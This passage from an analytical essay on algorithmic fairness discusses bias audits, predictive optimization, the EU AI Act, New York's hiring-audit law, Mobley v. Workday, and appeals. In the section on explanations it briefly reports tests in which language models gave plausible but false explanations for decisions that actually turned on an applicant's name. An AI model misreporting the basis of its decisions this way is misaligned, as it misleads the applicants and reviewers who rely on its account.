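Selbst and colleagues also object to defining fairness by results alone. In the United States, firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the result is the same. They add that developers who start with a model and work outward never reach the question of whether the institution should use one.

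In *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Balayn and Gürses criticize EU policy documents for suggesting that a debiased dataset guarantees a non-discriminatory system. They argue that if regulators rely on debiasing, the companies that supply the systems get to decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. They would keep debiasing for the narrow uses it suits, and give the people affected more power to contest a system or have it banned.

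### Narayanan's argument

Narayanan describes co-writing the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* as an exercise in disillusionment. The chapter's central argument is that "fair" might describe a model's statistics, such as its error rates, but these are only loosely connected to what happens to people. It might instead describe an institution's whole decision process, but looking at the model can't settle whether that process is fair.

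In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of White defendants. Narayanan imagines that they had found no difference. Even then, it would be doubtful whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, and whether a defendant can challenge a score that nobody explains. Comparing groups doesn't address these complaints, because they concern what the state owes every defendant.

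Hiring has a similar gap. Employers use automated video interviews and game-like tests mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as retail and call center work, and seldom to hire the engineers who build these tools. Narayanan thinks having to perform for a machine is demeaning. Poorer applicants bear most of that burden, but an audit of any single tool will miss it because the tool treats all the applicants who use it the same way.

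But "category error" seems too strong to us. Brakes are only one part of a car's safety, but a mechanic still learns something by testing them, because faulty brakes can make the car dangerous. Similarly, a model that marks women down will usually make hiring less fair, whatever the managers do next. The textbook took roughly this position, treating fairness measures as diagnostics for possible discrimination in the wider system, and never as constraints to satisfy.

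### Bias audits and whether hiring tools work

Narayanan's most practical complaint is that audits of hiring software leave out whether it predicts job performance. A bias audit can't show this, because software that picked candidates by coin toss would also pass. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knew when writing in August 2025, none had ever let independent auditors test how well its product predicts job performance.

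The few outside tests are not encouraging. In 2021 journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting gave Retorio, a program that rates applicants from video, the same recording with and without a bookshelf digitally added to the background. Both the bookshelf and a pair of glasses raised the score a lot.

This criticism doesn't apply to every hiring test. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of 15 firms, a questionnaire scored by a formula increased how long recruits stayed. Length of stay is a flawed label, but the result shows that an employer can check a tool against later outcomes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) recommends that developers work through questions about validity before they decide whether to build a system.

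American employment law considers both a test's results and the employer's reasons for using it. Selbst and colleagues explain that a breach of the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a disparate impact case. A bias audit usually stops there, but the law then lets the employer defend its test as job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test with a smaller gap between groups.

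### Why a model can be easier to check than a manager

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case on the other side in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that discrimination by people is hard to prove because managers can hide their reasons and may not know them. With a model, people choose the label, the inputs and the training records. If the law makes them keep the evidence, a court can examine each choice and run the model again with one fact changed.

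The difference in evidence is large. Suppose a recruiter sees 100 men and 100 women with equally good files and interviews 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A gap at least that big would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it proves little, and nobody can ask the recruiter to judge the same 200 people afresh. With a model, an auditor can change the sex on all 200 files and list every decision that changes. (A model can still pass that test while using proxies for sex.)

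Measured disparities have also led organizations to change or abandon their systems. The maker of the hospital software changed its label after Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias. Narayanan gives three other examples: Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon abandoned its résumé model, and a British police force revised a risk tool over concern that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. But Narayanan counts few such cases and attributes them to public scrutiny and legal threats.

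The two camps agree more than they appear to. Kleinberg and his co-authors also want courts to examine the whole process, and they say the benefits depend on record-keeping rules. In the hospital case, researchers found the fault by testing a model's output, and the remedy was a new decision about what the program was for, which reweighing the old spending records wouldn't have achieved.

Measurement can't determine how much correction is right. In 2016 Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and reporters found that the service covered White residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. That ratio is easy to compute, but how far a retailer should make up for a history of segregation is a political question. Narayanan thinks researchers have mostly avoided the work of persuading the public about it.

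### The case against predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan, goes further. Its target is the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide about that person on the strength of the prediction. They list seven recurring faults. Five are by now familiar:

- The label differs from what the institution cares about.
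- The people in the training data differ from those the model later judges.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Adjusting the model doesn't remove the causes of differences between groups.
- People have little chance to contest the result.

Automated decisions can go wrong because applicants learn to game the inputs, or because a prediction doesn't show what to do. Narayanan's chapter gives the example of two students with the same risk of dropping out, one failing her courses and the other planning to leave for a funded start-up. Only the first needs tutoring. A lender has the same problem when two borrowers may each miss a payment but a month's grace would let only one of them catch up.

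The four argue that because these faults are so common, developers should have to show that their system avoids them before anyone treats it as legitimate.

One defense of automated decisions is that human decision-makers have most of the same faults. A loan officer also predicts who will repay, learns only from approved loans, and makes decisions that are hard to contest. In the bail study by Kleinberg and others, the model appeared to do better than the judges, which is a strong reason to prefer it if someone has to predict.

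But that comparison doesn't test whether detention is justified in the first place. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents dreaded even short stays so much that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. A tool may therefore predict better than judges and still not be accurate enough to justify jailing anyone.

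Another alternative is to rely less on prediction. Governments often rank people by simple public categories, as the United States did when it offered Covid vaccines by age and occupation. Such rules are crude, since a bank that required three recorded loans would turn away every newcomer, including reliable ones. But a rejected newcomer would know which condition she had failed, and voters or customers could argue about that condition.

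Spending on more places in a program can also do more good than spending on predictions, as Juan Perdomo has shown under certain conditions. Suppose a city has $100,000 for job training at $1,000 a place, and half of the applicants badly need it. Drawing names at random fills 100 places, 50 of them on average with people in need. A model that costs $20,000 leaves money for 80 places. If 60% of the people it picks are in need, the program reaches 48 of them, and if 70% are, it reaches 56. The model does better than the random draw only if more than 62.5% of the people it picks are in need.

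We think the objections are more useful as a list of things to check than as a general verdict. Lenders can see whether the loans they make are repaid, while employers often lack even a decent measure of job performance. The burden of proof seems reasonable for both, but lenders can meet more of it.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Lawmakers have drawn the boundary of the system in different places.

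| | Differences between groups | Whether the tool works | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must look for bias and reduce it | Systems must be appropriately accurate | Duties for hiring and credit start in December 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly audit of selection rates by sex and race | No requirement | In force, poorly enforced |
| American employment law | Courts compare selection rates | Employers may have to justify a test that produces a large gap | *Mobley v. Workday* awaits a hearing in March 2027 |

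The AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* summarizes the requirements for their training data, which must be relevant, representative and free of errors, and must reflect the setting in which the system will operate. The article itself requires the data to be free of errors only to the best extent possible. Amsterdam's welfare model would have had trouble meeting the requirement about setting, because it was trained on a far more suspicious mix of cases than it later faced. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, which at least makes the choice of label visible.

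None of this would add the reason for a fourteen-month gap to the data. A dataset can represent the applicants perfectly and still record only that some of them have gaps. Other articles of the act deal with the decision itself. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee, which includes understanding their limits, resisting overreliance on them, and overriding them. Article 86 gives someone harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

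Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for this class of systems. By that update, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published. The right to an explanation concerns the same systems, so applicants may have to wait for it too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

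The same regulation makes debiasing easier. Companies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when other data won't do. This permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to the organizations that use them and to other AI systems, under strict safeguards. One safeguard could cause trouble because it requires a company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If the mix of applicants changes a year later, the company will have to collect the data again to notice the change. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* points out that collecting such data is hard, because people's answers are often incomplete and guesses about their group are often wrong.

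New York City's law is much narrower. Employers who rely heavily on an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate its selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity each year. They must also publish a summary and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The auditor can pool data from several employers, and the pooled rates might not match any one employer's. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

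Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and few conclude that it does. Researchers who checked 391 employers for a 2024 study found audits from 18. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

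### Who is responsible in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026.

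More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings, in which Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that a court could judge the software's role only one job at a time. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

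This case is awkward for the view that fairness belongs to the whole process, because Workday's defense is a version of that view. If recruiters, settings and software together produce a rejection, the supplier of one part can blame the others, and an employer can blame the supplier. Connecticut has blocked the employer's argument. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

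The case is also a test of the claim that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its features scored them, and that the data handed over in the lawsuit don't include age. If so, the records that Kleinberg and his co-authors relied on for detecting discrimination are missing.

Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether the software was harmless or badly biased. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants at both sets of employers.

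### What explanations and appeals can add

An appeal is the most direct way to bring unrecorded facts into a decision, because the applicant usually knows them. The woman with the gap can say that she was nursing her father and no longer has to. The newcomer can produce records of her nine loans abroad, and the man can bring a letter from his sister. But he may not know about the depot's closure, and if he did, he would have no reason to mention it. Appeals bring in facts that help the person appealing, and they correct only refusals.

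Applicants also need to know why they were rejected so that they can respond. Suppose the employer's formula subtracts 0.05 points for each month out of work, and the cutoff for an interview is 3.5. The woman's fourteen-month gap lowers her score from 3.8 to 3.1. She can respond if the employer tells her this, but not if it tells her only that "your match score was too low." When a language model makes the decision, even a specific reason may be false. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models produced plausible explanations for decisions that had actually changed when the applicant's name was changed.

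After she explains, a reviewer has to judge how many of the 0.7 points to give back, because the formula has no input for her reason. The evidence on how well reviewers make such judgments is mixed. In a study Narayanan cites, only 10% of the judges who overruled a risk score did better than the score. Those judges seemed to use information that the score lacked. Other overrides had a moral basis, such as a young defendant's lesser blame, which a prediction of risk doesn't measure.

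Good evidence shows that borrowers can correct their credit records by challenging them. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had researchers help 1,001 people check their credit reports, which lenders use to decide who gets a mortgage. About a quarter found an error that might have mattered, a fifth got a report changed by disputing it, and 13% saw a credit score change. But a dispute only corrects facts that someone recorded wrongly. Borrowers can also add a short statement to a disputed file, but the scoring formulas ignore it.

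There is much less evidence that appeals bring in missing context, particularly in hiring, where rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. The effects of not having appeals are clearer. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped officials accuse families of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and without a proper chance to reply. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

European data protection law entitles people to have a human review certain fully automated decisions, and to contest them. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So a bank can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

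Institutions resist appeals mainly because appeals cost money, and they often automated to save money. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a person to make the final decision. Software might handle part of the appeals work by explaining decisions, checking documents and passing unusual cases to staff. In 2025, Narayanan thought this was still some way off. Language models have improved a lot since then, but they can still produce fluent explanations that are untrue.

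Appeals can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20 of 100 reliable borrowers in each of two groups. In the first group 10 of the 20 appeal, but in the second only 4 do, because they have less time or less trust in the lender. If half of the appeals in each group succeed, the lender still wrongly refuses 15 people in the first group and 18 in the second. Nobody is worse off than before the appeals, but the second group has gained less.

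An employer could avoid this by asking about gaps before it rejects anyone. It can search its scores for applicants who fall below 3.5 only because of a gap, and invite each of them to explain it if they wish. Far fewer people would then face a personal question than if it were on the application form, and the woman wouldn't have to complain to get a hearing.
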